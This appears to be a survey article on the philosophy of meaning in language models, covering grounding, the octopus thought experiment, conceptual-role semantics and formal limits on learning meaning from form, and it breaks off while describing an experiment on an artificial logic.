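# Whether training data alone can fix what a language model's internal states mean

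## What it means to treat a language model as a closed system

Treating a language model as a closed system means holding that the model and its training data settle what its internal states mean, and that no other fact about the world plays a part. A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers until the program predicts a large body of writing well. In the process, the program acquires internal states that people can often read as standing for things such as a city, a grammatical role, or the truth of a sentence. The closed-system view interests philosophers of language because it bears on how any symbol comes to be about anything. It also matters to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's outputs by finding the internal parts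 responsible for them, because its researchers routinely label internal states with human words.

### How a model turns text into probabilities

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate next-word prediction with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word and "the" a probability of 0.33. To write text, the program picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase and calculates again. Once "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77. Answering a question works the same way, because answers tend to follow questions in the training text. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely next word, and "Darwin" is likely to follow it.

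The model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, but words in other languages are split more. For example, a 12-word German title by Einstein becomes 27 tokens. The model represents each token as a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and transforms these vectors through a series of layers. The vector it computes at one layer for one position in the text is called an activation. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every token it could produce next.

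Training sets the model's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that the model predicts a token, compares the prediction with the token that came next, and shifts its parameters to make that token more probable in that context. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. The training distribution is the statistical make-up of such data.

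No step in this procedure refers to what the words are about, yet words with similar meanings end up with vectors close together. The usual explanation is the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Someone who has never seen the word "difficult" can infer much of its meaning from sentences about difficult decisions and difficult climbs, if they know that people also call decisions and climbs "hard". Training a model on prediction moves the vectors for the two words closer together for a related reason. Mostly the same tokens follow both words, so nearby vectors give good predictions for both.

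The hypothesis goes back to the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth. In *Distributional Structure* (1954), Harris defined the distribution of an element as the sum of all its environments, and proposed that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same sentences, except those that compare the two terms. "Oculist" and "lawyer" share only some environments, and Harris took the amount of difference as a rough measure of how far apart the meanings are. He claimed only a correlation, and in the same paper he denied that the distributional structure of a language matches, one to one, any independent structure of meaning.

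Computational work on language often quotes Firth's line "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep*, point out that he was describing only one mode of meaning, the habitual pairing of words. He thought a full account also needed the "context of situation": the people present, what they were doing, the objects around them and the effects of their words. Harris treated language as a pattern detached from that context, and Brunila and LaViolette find that his outlook prevails in the computational work that quotes Firth. Of the two founders of the distributional hypothesis, only Harris lends much support to a closed system, and even he relied on native speakers to judge which sounds count as the same. The distributional hypothesis explains why a model's vectors carry information about meaning, but showing that meaning consists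 in distribution takes a further argument.

### Evidence, meaning and method

People who call a language model a closed system may mean any of three things. The evidence claim is that the model learned only from text. The meaning claim, which is the closed-system view proper, is that the relations among texts, and among the states the model forms from them, determine what each state means. The method claim is that an interpreter needs only the model's weights and the text.

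The evidence claim can be true while the other two are false. Suppose someone knows an ancient city only from books. All their evidence is verbal, yet it is natural to think that the city's name refers to the city because a chain of writers leads back to people who lived there. The name would still refer to that city even if half of what the books reported were wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about training data in a 2026 blog post on their paper: text bears the world's imprint because creatures who live in the world produce it. It is disputed whether such an indirect link is enough to give a model's states meaning. But since it might be enough, the fact that a model learned only from text does not entail that its states are only about text.

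The method claim needs separate support. Suppose an outside fact, such as which city a community of speakers was talking about, helps fix what a state means. An interpreter with only the weights and the text might still guess the meaning correctly, because the text holds so many traces of the world, but could not check the guess. The method claim could also fail in practice even if the meaning claim is true. If the relations that fix meaning are spread across trillions of tokens, nobody may be able to examine them all.

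### What interpreters look for inside a model

People talking about what a model "has inside it" often confuse an internal state with the thing it represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends two terms from philosophy to keep them apart. The vehicle is the internal state that represents something, and the content is what it represents. In an example from the blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway*, the printed lines on a map are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Reference is the relation between a word or internal state and the thing in the world it is about, such as the relation between "Paris" and the city.

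Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for vehicles and contents alike, sometimes within a single paper. The vehicle sense is the more useful. A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that interpreters treat as standing for something, such as a unit in an image model that becomes active when the picture contains a curve. (A direction is a particular weighted combination of the numbers in an activation.)

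Researchers can look for features with a probe, a small decoder trained to read a chosen property from activations. For example, they might record a model's activations on a few thousand sentences, label each sentence true or false, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. Williams and colleagues describe two studies from 2023, one by Azaria and Mitchell and one by Burns and colleagues, in which probes of different designs recovered the truth value of sentences from activations. Azaria and Mitchell presented this as extracting the model's beliefs. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that a state that carries information counts as a belief only if the system uses it to produce behaviour appropriate to what is believed. A successful probe shows that a decoder can read the information from the activations, but it takes another experiment to show whether the model uses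 it.

A probe also finds only what a researcher thought to look for. Foundation Model Engineering's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAE)* gives this as the reason to use a method without labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The researcher then inspects the texts on which a feature is active. If nearly all of them mention the Golden Gate Bridge, the researcher labels the feature "Golden Gate Bridge". Depending on the researcher's choices, an SAE may produce fewer, broader features or more, narrower ones. Williams and colleagues note that the field has no principled basis for choosing between these decompositions, though they doubt that a single true one exists.

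In the bridge example, the texts all contain certain strings of characters and are all about a certain bridge. The feature's content could be either, and the label doesn't settle which. Williams and colleagues list a vehicle's relations to inputs, outputs, training examples and other vehicles as things that might decide this. For a model trained only on text, these relations all stay within the closed system if an input is just a string, but the system is open if what the string is about also counts.

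### The dictionary written only in Chinese

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this difficulty in 1990 about an older kind of AI, programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Suppose a learner knows no language and has only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner could keep looking them up forever without discovering what any of them stands for. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols that a system handles purely by their shapes could refer to things in the world without getting their meaning from the people who read them.

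The dictionary example depends on the learner having no first language. A scholar who spoke English might decipher parts of the dictionary by drawing on English and ordinary experience. An interpreter who labels a model's features in English can draw on the same knowledge, so successful labelling does not show that the weights and the training text alone are enough to fix what the features mean.

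Harnad and co-workers measured how many of a dictionary's words must be connected to the world before definitions can supply the rest. They treated the dictionary as a graph, with an arrow from each defining word to each word it helps to define, and looked for the smallest set of words whose removal leaves no circles of definition. According to *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), about 10% of the words form a "Kernel" from which definitions can reach all the others, and the smallest sufficient sets inside it amount to about 1% of the dictionary. Many different sets of that size would suffice. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) puts the size of such a set at around 1,000 words. He insists that a learner can learn from definitions only by starting with words already connected to their referents. On his account, a text-only model has no such words, so its definitions can teach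 a human reader but remain ungrounded for the model.

Older programs computed with symbols, whose shapes are arbitrary. Language models compute with vectors, and training gives each vector a position that reflects how people use a word. But that position is a relation to other vectors, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that, on the face of it, the system is still closed. Their vector grounding problem asks how vectors that a model manipulates by algebra alone could refer to things in the world without depending on an outside interpreter. They treat this as a separate question from whether a model understands anything or has a mind. People who think text-trained vectors cannot refer often appeal to a thought experiment about an octopus that imitates telegraph messages from their statistics. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models circumvent the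 grounding problem because they operate on content that people have already grounded.

### Five things called grounding

Part of the trouble in this debate is that "grounding" has several meanings. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing in the world it is about | "Dog" and a dog |
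| Sensorimotor | A word's representation and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Football" and the look of a pitch or the movement of a kick |
| Relational | A word's representation and those of other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried", "male" |
| Communicative | The interpretations of two people in conversation | Asking a speaker to rephrase an ambiguous remark |
| Epistemic | Language and a store of information | MYCIN, a medical program that looked up symptoms in a base of rules |

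Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude by elimination that the vector grounding problem concerns only referential grounding. Harnad proposed sensorimotor grounding, which ties elementary symbols to representations that come from the senses. But this ties one representation to another, without explaining how a sensory representation of a dog refers to the dog. If it refers to the dog by resembling it, then the resemblance explains the reference, and the tie between representations does not. William Rapaport had already made a similar objection, quoted in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), that this sort of grounding does not get anyone out of the circle of words and "at best, it widens the circle". Communicative grounding presupposes that the speakers' representations already have content, and epistemic grounding presupposes that the entries in the knowledge base do.

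Relational grounding is the kind that a closed system can most plausibly supply. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that it may be enough for logical words such as "and", whose meaning arguably consists in the inferences they license, but they consider these words a small and special group because "and" does not name a thing. A defender of the closed-system view would dispute that restriction, so the elimination argument does not refute the view on its own, though it does show what its defenders have to explain. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, considers the vector grounding problem unsolved and agrees that the referential sense is the relevant one. Referential grounding is by definition whatever connects an internal state to the thing it is about, independently of any reader's interpretation, and it is still an open question what that connection consists in.

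### Models that learn from more than text

The evidence claim no longer fits most models that people use, and a model trained purely to predict text has become a limiting case. Jurafsky and Martin separate pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, from later stages that train it to follow instructions, match human preferences and reason. By 2026 many deployed models also train on images and learn from the results of tools, such as the output of programs they write. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and records of a robot's movements.

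A model trained only on text is still the case to examine first. If relations among texts can settle what its states mean, other kinds of training may improve performance but aren't needed for meaning. If those relations aren't enough, the next question is what kind of training would be, and adding another kind of data may not help. An image reaches the model as an array of numbers, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model with image inputs still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels. Human ratings may do more, since a rater who rewards accurate answers applies a standard that depends on facts about the world.

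Three views compete over where meaning in a language model could come from. One is that text alone gives a model no meaning, because form without a link to the world is only form. On another, meaning lies in relations inside the model, which comes closest to the closed-system view. The remaining view is that models inherit reference from the people who wrote the text and from the training that shaped the model's states. It can accept the evidence claim while rejecting the meaning claim. Arguments, theorems and experiments bear on the choice between the three at five points:

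- whether a model's internal structure can pick out a single interpretation;
- whether the structure a model learns from text matches the structure of the world;
- whether the label on a feature holds beyond the data that researchers used to find it;
- whether anyone can translate a model's states into English without an outside check;
- whether human concepts and model concepts match at all.

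## The view that text alone gives a model no meaning

The best-known statement of this view is *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, where NLU stands for natural language understanding. They argued that a system trained only on linguistic form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". Proponents agree that a text-only model is closed off from the world and conclude that its outputs and internal states have no meaning of their own.

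### Form, meaning and the octopus

Bender and Koller's argument depends on how they define form, communicative intent and meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, the bytes of a text file or the movements of a speaker's mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve with an utterance, such as getting someone to open a window, and it concerns something outside language. Meaning is the relation between the two, a set of pairs (e, i) in which the expression e can be used to evoke the communicative intent i. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e.

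The argument is that a language model's training data contain expressions but no intents, and that nobody can learn a relation between two kinds of thing from examples of only one. The conclusion is that a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it is trained on.

The weak point is the claim that a relation cannot be learned from only one side of it. Expressions carry traces of the intents behind them. In ordinary text, for example, answers follow questions, and people comply with requests or refuse them. Without such traces, the claim would be hard to dispute. How much a learner could recover from them is partly a mathematical question.

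Bender and Koller illustrated their argument with a story. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, it cuts the cable and answers one castaway as if it were the other. It manages small talk. Then the castaway writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail, because it has no idea what bears and sticks are and cannot work out a new use for them. In an appendix, they put a similar request to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and got no usable advice.

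People draw two conclusions from the octopus example, and only one is still plausible. The other, that a system trained on text will fail at new practical questions, is a prediction that later models have undermined. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to another of Bender and Koller's examples, how to build a coconut catapult. A defender could reply that models have read many accounts of bears and weapons, which the castaways' chat did not include. That may well explain the models' success, but a defender who says this gives up the prediction, because Bender and Koller held that the amount of text didn't matter.

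The other conclusion is that the octopus's messages have no meaning of their own, however good they are. Coelho Mollo and Millière restate the story so that the octopus never fails and the castaways may never notice the switch. Even then, it seems that "coconut" means something only to the castaway who reads it. Bender and Koller also argued that when a reply makes sense to her, she is the one making sense of it. No conversation could test this conclusion, because the octopus's messages might be exactly those a person would send, so defending it requires an argument about what meaning requires.

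### Whether meaning requires intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye first use ambiguous words to argue that intentions are needed to fix meaning. Suppose Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what the object is, so her listeners naturally think she means the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention helped to fix what "bat" meant, even though another reading was more natural. Pronouns raise the same difficulty. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her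 red glasses", the words alone do not settle who was wearing whose glasses.

They then extend the point to all words. A string of letters has no meaning in itself and could mean different things in infinitely many possible languages. Conventions give it a meaning in English, but a speaker still has to follow one set of conventions. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English.

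Speakers rarely think about any of this, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit attitudes. An implicit belief about what words mean is a correspondence between a speaker's concepts and the words she understands. An implicit intention is a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. If Sita's thought about a flying mammal leads her to say "bat", that connection is her intention to refer to the mammal.

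This is a modest requirement, and a language model might seem able to meet it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons why it cannot:

- Splitting text into tokens often produces pieces that are not units of meaning.
- The letters "bat" get the same vector whether the text is about animals or sport.
- The same kind of network can process protein sequences or brain scans, and its vectors carry no information about which kind of data they encode.
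- Training adjusts the model to predict tokens, so any intention it had would be an intention to predict tokens.
- A model picks each token partly at random from candidates that need not express the same thought, whereas Sita chooses among different ways to say one thing.

The point about "bat" is true only of the model's input. In later layers, the activation at the word's position also depends on the surrounding text, so it differs between a passage about caves and one about cricket. When a model is writing, the state that leads it to output "bat" also differs between the two subjects. If the state in the cave passage represented flying mammals, its connection to the output would be an intention by Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition. The point about proteins is no stronger, because a neuron in the visual cortex can detect edges without carrying the information that its signals are about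 sight.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that even if a model had one vector for every basic unit of a language, infinitely many interpretations of those vectors would remain open. Much of their case against models rests on this claim. The "bat" cases support the demand for intentions without assuming anything about machines, so the demand itself does not beg the question. But the argument that models cannot meet it assumes that models' internal states do not represent things in the world, which critics dispute.

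Intentions also cannot explain all meaning. Sita's intention can fix the meaning of "bat" only because her concept of a bat already means something. If that concept needed a further intention to give it meaning, so would the concepts in that intention, and so on without end. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the visual cortex's edge detectors as an example of a more basic kind of representation, which has content though nobody intends anything by it. So even if a model's outputs need intentions to have meaning, its internal states may not.

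### How meaningless outputs could be useful

If a model's outputs mean nothing, it is odd that people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with an example adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. An ant crawling across the sand happens to leave a trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window". Sita would automatically read the trail as a sentence about whichever kind of bat came to mind. In effect, she would be pretending that a competent English speaker had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning a reader supplies in this way ersatz meaning.

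The pretence can be worthwhile. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it outputs "A bat is a mammal and can fly." The reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, because that reading answers the question and is likely to teach her something. If "bat" meant the kind used in sport, the sentence would be obviously false. She can gain knowledge from the output even though, on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, nobody has told her anything. They leave open how such knowledge is possible, since it cannot count as testimony.

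Ersatz meaning explains why a model's answer about bats seems meaningful, but not why such answers are so often true. Someone who tried to learn zoology from ant trails that happened to look like writing would learn very little. The difference must come from how the model produced its answer, and so from its training on what people wrote about bats. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a model to a photocopier, whose copies derive their meaning from the original. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning because the machine preserves the meaning of her text, whereas a model responds only to statistics. They imagine a community whose language has the syntax of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would learn the same weights and produce the same outputs.

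This does not show that either model's outputs are meaningless. Someone who thinks models inherit reference from their training text can say that the two models mean different things, as the two communities do, even though their weights are the same. The example is also hard to work out in detail. People write "snow is white" partly because snow is white, so the two communities' texts would have the same statistics only if their subject matter had much the same structure.

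### Text that people have already grounded

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé attribute the usefulness of a model's outputs to its training text. They compare two routes from a question to a claim about the world. On the human route, a person consults and interprets texts, and can also experience the world directly. On the model's route, a person writes a prompt, the model computes an output, and the person interprets it. This second route includes no experience of the world, and only the person's interpretation connects the words to the world.

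On this account, the texts already have meaning because the people who wrote them had seen snow, grasped objects, and had to justify their claims to others. A model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France" in certain contexts, and its outputs reflect patterns that come from what those people knew. Floridi and colleagues conclude that models circumvent the symbol grounding problem without solving it, and that inheriting meaning from people's writing is not the same as possessing it.

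Floridi and colleagues use the same comparison to define error. For a person in situation h, let P_human(h) be the set of propositions that a well-informed person could draw from reliable texts, and let P_AI(h) be the set that a reader would draw from the model's answer. The answer is sound if P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), meaning that everything in the second set is also in the first. Anything in the answer outside P_human(h) is a hallucination, such as the refund policy for bereaved passengers that an Air Canada chatbot invented. They think such failures are inevitable, because a system without grounding cannot distinguish a likely sentence from a true one. They recommend search tools and checking to make sound answers more common. But they do not think that these, or images or robot sensors, would give a model grounding, because all of them only supply more representations to process.

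The comparison of the two routes states their position clearly but does not prove it, because it assumes that the reader does the interpreting. Their argument about robots may also apply to people, since a brain receives signals from the eyes, not the objects themselves. They answer that robots lack "experiential access", but then the dispute is about experience as well as reference. They also count an author as connected to Paris even if the connection comes from reading reliable historical documents, so they need to explain why training on the same documents does not connect a model to the city.

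Harnad distinguishes direct sensorimotor grounding from indirect verbal grounding. Someone shipwrecked on an island full of mushrooms can learn directly which are edible by trying them and finding out what happens. Someone who already knows the difference can explain it in words, but only if the learner knows what those words refer to. "Grounding cannot be indirect all the way down, otherwise there is no bottom," he writes. A person who reads about Paris can build on words learned through contact with things, but a model has no such words, so in Harnad's view it lacks both kinds of grounding.

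In December 2025, Harnad replied to Floridi and colleagues in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*. He agrees that models depend on other people's grounding, but says that they are "cheating" rather than circumventing the symbol grounding problem. He thinks they pass the Turing test, which requires conversation indistinguishable from a person's, by using a vast store of human text as crib notes. For grounding, he would require a robot whose actions, as well as its words, were indistinguishable from a person's. The robot would have to learn what to do with things as well as sense and name them.

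The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has suggested to Harnad that the methods behind language models could extend to sensors and eventually to movement. Harnad objects that this would put an ungrounded vocabulary into a robot from the top down. He thinks the robot would have to learn its first words through its own actions, and could then use the language model only as a reference book.

Harnad's emphasis on action improves on the idea that words need links to sensory images, because a poisonous mushroom makes the learner ill whatever images the learner associates with it. But if action matters because it provides feedback that depends on how the world is, a body may be only one way to get that feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière think training a chatbot to give accurate answers is another, and this is one of their main arguments that models can refer.

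### Whether a text-trained model has access to the world

The claim that models have no access to the world is true in one sense. A model trained only on text has had no direct contact with coconuts, and without tools it can't check what it writes about them. But coconuts led people to write about them, and those texts changed the model's weights, so the model is indirectly causally linked to coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the arrangement of words often reflects the arrangement of things. "Veni, vidi, vici" lists Caesar's acts in the order they happened, and words for closely related things tend to occur near each other. Form is therefore less separate from the world than Bender and Koller's argument requires.

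People rely on indirect links too. Most have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it. In their later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that models differ substantially from the biological case because they depend completely on other people's contact with the world. Harnad would say this difference is decisive, since people who talk about uranium learned some of their other words through direct contact with things.

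Both sides agree that a causal link is not enough for meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that "not every effect of a cause is a representation of its cause". Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same point with smoke, which carries information about fire but does not represent fire merely by doing so. They think an internal state must also have the function of carrying the information, so that it can be wrong. Bender and Koller's argument is about what a learner could work out from text, so it leaves open whether training could give a state such a function without the model working anything out.

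### What the view implies for labels on internal states

If text alone gives a model no meaning, then any meaning assigned to its internal states comes from the person interpreting them, and a feature that a researcher labels "Golden Gate Bridge" is not itself about the bridge. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss outputs, but their claim that a model's vectors are open to infinitely many interpretations applies equally to features.

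Such a label could still help a researcher predict which texts will activate the feature, or how strengthening the feature will change the outputs, and experiments could prove those predictions wrong. But the label could not be wrong about the feature's content, because the feature would have none. Hattiangadi and Schoubye advise readers of a model's outputs to choose the interpretation likely to yield the most knowledge, and a researcher could choose labels in the same way.

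If text alone gives a model no meaning, that would limit what interpretability research can claim. Suppose a feature is active on texts that people would call deceptive. A researcher could report that pattern and use it to flag outputs for review, but could not conclude that the model represents deception. If another researcher gave the feature a different label that led to the same predictions, no further fact about the model would show which label was right.

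## The view that meaning lies in relations inside the model

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that a concept's meaning comes mostly from its conceptual role, the pattern of relations and inferences that links it to other concepts. They think language models have probably acquired much of this pattern from text. They reject Bender and Koller's assumption that an expression gets its meaning from a relation to something outside language.

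### Why meaning might not be reference

Some expressions have meaning even though they refer to nothing. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although nobody has made one, and "perpetual motion machine" although making one is impossible. Expressions can also refer to the same thing but differ in meaning. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once thought they referred to different objects.

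Piantadosi and Hill think that even words for ordinary objects get their most important properties from their relations to other concepts. A country could make its postage stamps out of clear glass, or make them too small to see or larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. People don't consider all these cases when they learn the word, but they can still recognise them as stamps, because a stamp is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. The concept therefore depends on the concepts of payment, letters and delivery. When credit cards became a new form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

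Another example, from the philosopher Ned Block, is the equation f = ma, which does not define force, mass or acceleration separately but states how the three are related. Most people who use it can't say what mass ultimately is, but that does not make their thoughts about mass meaningless.

If meaning is conceptual role, what a model's internal states mean depends on how they relate to each other. For example, a model that assigns a high probability to the claim that people put stamps on letters so that the letters can be delivered has acquired part of the role of "stamp". A model's architecture, training data and training objective may reveal little about these relations, so researchers have to examine the states themselves to tell what they mean, or whether they mean anything.

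Piantadosi and Hill compare text to the moon's movements to explain how a learner could pick up such roles from it. Gravity produced those movements, so an astronomer can work back from measurements to a theory of gravity. Similarly, human concepts produced the text, so a learner might work back from the text to the concepts. They also cite work on dynamical systems in which researchers reconstructed the shape of a many-dimensional system from a series of measurements of one quantity. This shows that a learner can sometimes recover a lot from a seemingly poor record. They say it is an empirical question whether predicting text achieves this, and they take models' success on tasks that depend on relations between concepts as evidence that it partly does.

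### What the view offers an interpreter

This view favours closed-system interpretation more than any other account of meaning does. If a state's meaning is its relations to other states, everything that fixes the meaning is in the model, and a researcher can investigate it by experiment. The training data explain how the relations arose but add nothing to the meaning. Because states have content on this view, a researcher can also label them wrongly. For example, the label "postage stamp" would be wrong for a feature if strengthening that feature made no difference to what the model predicted about letters, payment or delivery.

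How far meaning can lie inside the model depends on what counts as part of a representation's role. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, defines a representation's meaning as its role in the agent's cognitive life, including perception and decision-making as well as thought, so a text-only model's representations could have only part of such a role. William Rapaport defends a narrower version in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, where an expression's meaning is its role in the complete system of expressions and nothing external contributes. Only the narrower version fully supports the view that meaning lies in relations inside the model. Piantadosi and Hill take a less strict view, treating reference as an optional part of a conceptual role, relevant to some concepts but not others, and they expect that perception and action would enrich a model's concepts.

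If a concept's meaning depends on its place in a "complete system", a difference anywhere in the system changes every meaning in it. Philosophers call this holism. Since no model has exactly a human's system of beliefs, no English label for a model's state would be exactly right. Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, contrasts holism with molecularism, on which a small part of the system is enough to fix a concept's meaning. For example, "chase" might mean "try to catch", which people with very different beliefs could share. An interpreter who takes this option has to say which relations belong to the meaning and which are merely things the model has learned. Piantadosi and Hill avoid the choice by claiming only that models' concepts approximate human ones.

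Researchers also dispute whether models have conceptual roles at all. Much of Piantadosi and Hill's evidence concerns similarity, such as whether a model places words close together when people judge them to be alike. But Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that conceptual role traditionally also requires sensitivity to inference and to how concepts combine. A model could place "dog" and "animal" close together without inferring that dogs are animals, or while wrongly inferring that animals are dogs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether the theory applies to language models, arguing that their inferential patterns do not resemble the processing it describes. In contrast, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that relations among concepts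 derived from language models approximate human ones, though it says the match could improve in real-world grounding, combining concepts and abstract reasoning.

### Pavlick's case against ruling models out

The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick defends a weaker claim than Piantadosi and Hill's. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), she argues that a lack of grounding does not by itself show that a model's states have no meaning. In her view, critics often fail to distinguish the claim that meaning requires an intention to communicate from the claim that it requires a connection to the external world.

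Pavlick objects to the requirement that symbols be used to communicate, pointing out that people also use them to calculate. Someone might invent a notation to solve a problem and never show it to anyone, yet its symbols would still mean something. She objects to the requirement that symbols be connected to the world with the example "the first baby born on 1st July 2037", a phrase people can understand before any such baby exists. She also cites research on children's concept of a raccoon, in which no change to an animal's observable properties seemed to alter what the children thought made it a raccoon. She takes this to support the idea that the concept gets its meaning from its place in a theory about animals.

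The raccoon research can also be read the other way. If children think that something hidden makes an animal a raccoon, they seem to treat the word's correct use as depending on a fact about the animal, which their own beliefs could get wrong. Pavlick's argument does not depend on which reading is right, and she allows that reference may matter and that models might inherit it from people. She argues that informed people disagree about how much grounding contributes to human meaning, so nobody can rule out meaning in models just because they lack grounding. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), language-processing researchers were divided in a 2022 survey, with about half agreeing that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

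Pavlick therefore wants researchers to examine models' internal states. One useful method is to change a state and observe what follows. In a study she describes, researchers edited a model's stored information so that it treated Pierre Curie's field as medicine, and the model's predictions about his professional accomplishments changed to match. This is better evidence of a conceptual role than similarity is, because it shows that one piece of information affects what the model infers about another. Pavlick also proposes comparing the structure of text-only and grounded representations, for example those of colours. If the two had exactly the same structure, any computation on the grounded representations could in principle be carried out on the text-only ones.

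### What a learner could get from equality tests

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) uses mathematics to describe more exactly how much meaning text can carry. It starts from Bender and Koller's question of whether a system could learn what programs do just by reading code. Programmers often include tests in their code, such as writing `assert x == 3` after the line `x = 3` to check that x has the value 3. Programmers expect their tests to pass, so a large body of code contains many clues about which expressions have equal values.

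Merrill and colleagues imagined a learner with unlimited access to such clues. In their model, an assertion is a query about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and the answer is always correct. The learner can make any finite number of queries while it builds a representation of each expression. A second program then receives two representations and a context, and must decide without further queries whether the expressions have the same value there. If this procedure always gives the right answer for every language the learner might face, the learner can emulate the meaning of those languages, at least with respect to equality.

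Whether emulation is possible depends on a property called strong transparency. A language is strongly transparent if each expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. Simple sums meet this condition, since 2+2 is 4 wherever it occurs. A language with variables does not, because the value of x depends on what the program has assigned to it.

For strongly transparent languages, the learner can use a simple search. To represent 2+2, it goes through all strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each one equals 2+2. The first match is "4", so it stores the position of "4" in the list. The search for 1+3 stops at the same place, so two sums get the same stored number exactly when they are equal. The search always ends, because at worst it reaches the original expression. Since values never depend on context, the stored numbers give the right answer in every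 context.

When values can change with context, this may become impossible. Consider programs that define a function as follows:

`def leq(): return n < M`

Here n is a number written in the program that varies from one program to another, and M is a fixed limit, possibly infinite, that the learner doesn't know. The expression `leq()` equals `True` exactly when n is below M. Suppose the learner has tested programs with values of n up to 1,000, and the two expressions were equal every time. M could be infinite, or it could be 1,001. In a program where n is 5,000, the expressions are equal in the first case and unequal in the second. Testing larger numbers doesn't help, because a limit just above the largest n tested would give the same answers as an infinite one. Therefore, no algorithm can emulate all the languages in this family.

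This demanding standard requires correct answers in infinitely many contexts and allows no mistakes. If n had a known maximum, the learner could find M quickly by repeatedly halving the range. Someone who could run programs but had only finitely many results would be no better able than the learner to tell a very large limit from an infinite one. The advantage of running programs is that one can run the new program when the question comes up, whereas the second program in the theorem has to rely on what the learner stored. The theorem thus limits what can be learned in advance from finite evidence, whether or not that evidence is text.

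Merrill and colleagues expect natural languages to be harder than code, but they do not claim to have proved anything about them. Pavlick objects that the proof assumes meaning is reference. The objection has some force, because `leq()` and `True` can have the same value while playing different roles in a program. But the result still matters on the view that meaning is conceptual role, because which expressions are equal affects which inferences are correct.

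### Training models on an artificial logic

The theorems concern an ideal learner that chooses its own queries. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested whether ordinary training could achieve something similar. They created a language whose sentences combine T (true) and F (false) with "and", "or" and "not". The training data were 819.2 million sequences, each equating two sentences with the same truth value, such as "(T and F) = (F or F)". No sentence was directly labelled true or false.

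They trained two kinds of model, each with about 87 million parameters. One predicted the next token, like GPT-2, and the other filled in missing tokens, like RoBERTa (2019). They then trained probes to decide whether two new sentences had the same value. In a separate test without a probe, they checked whether the model gave the correct answer a higher probability where only one of T and F was correct.

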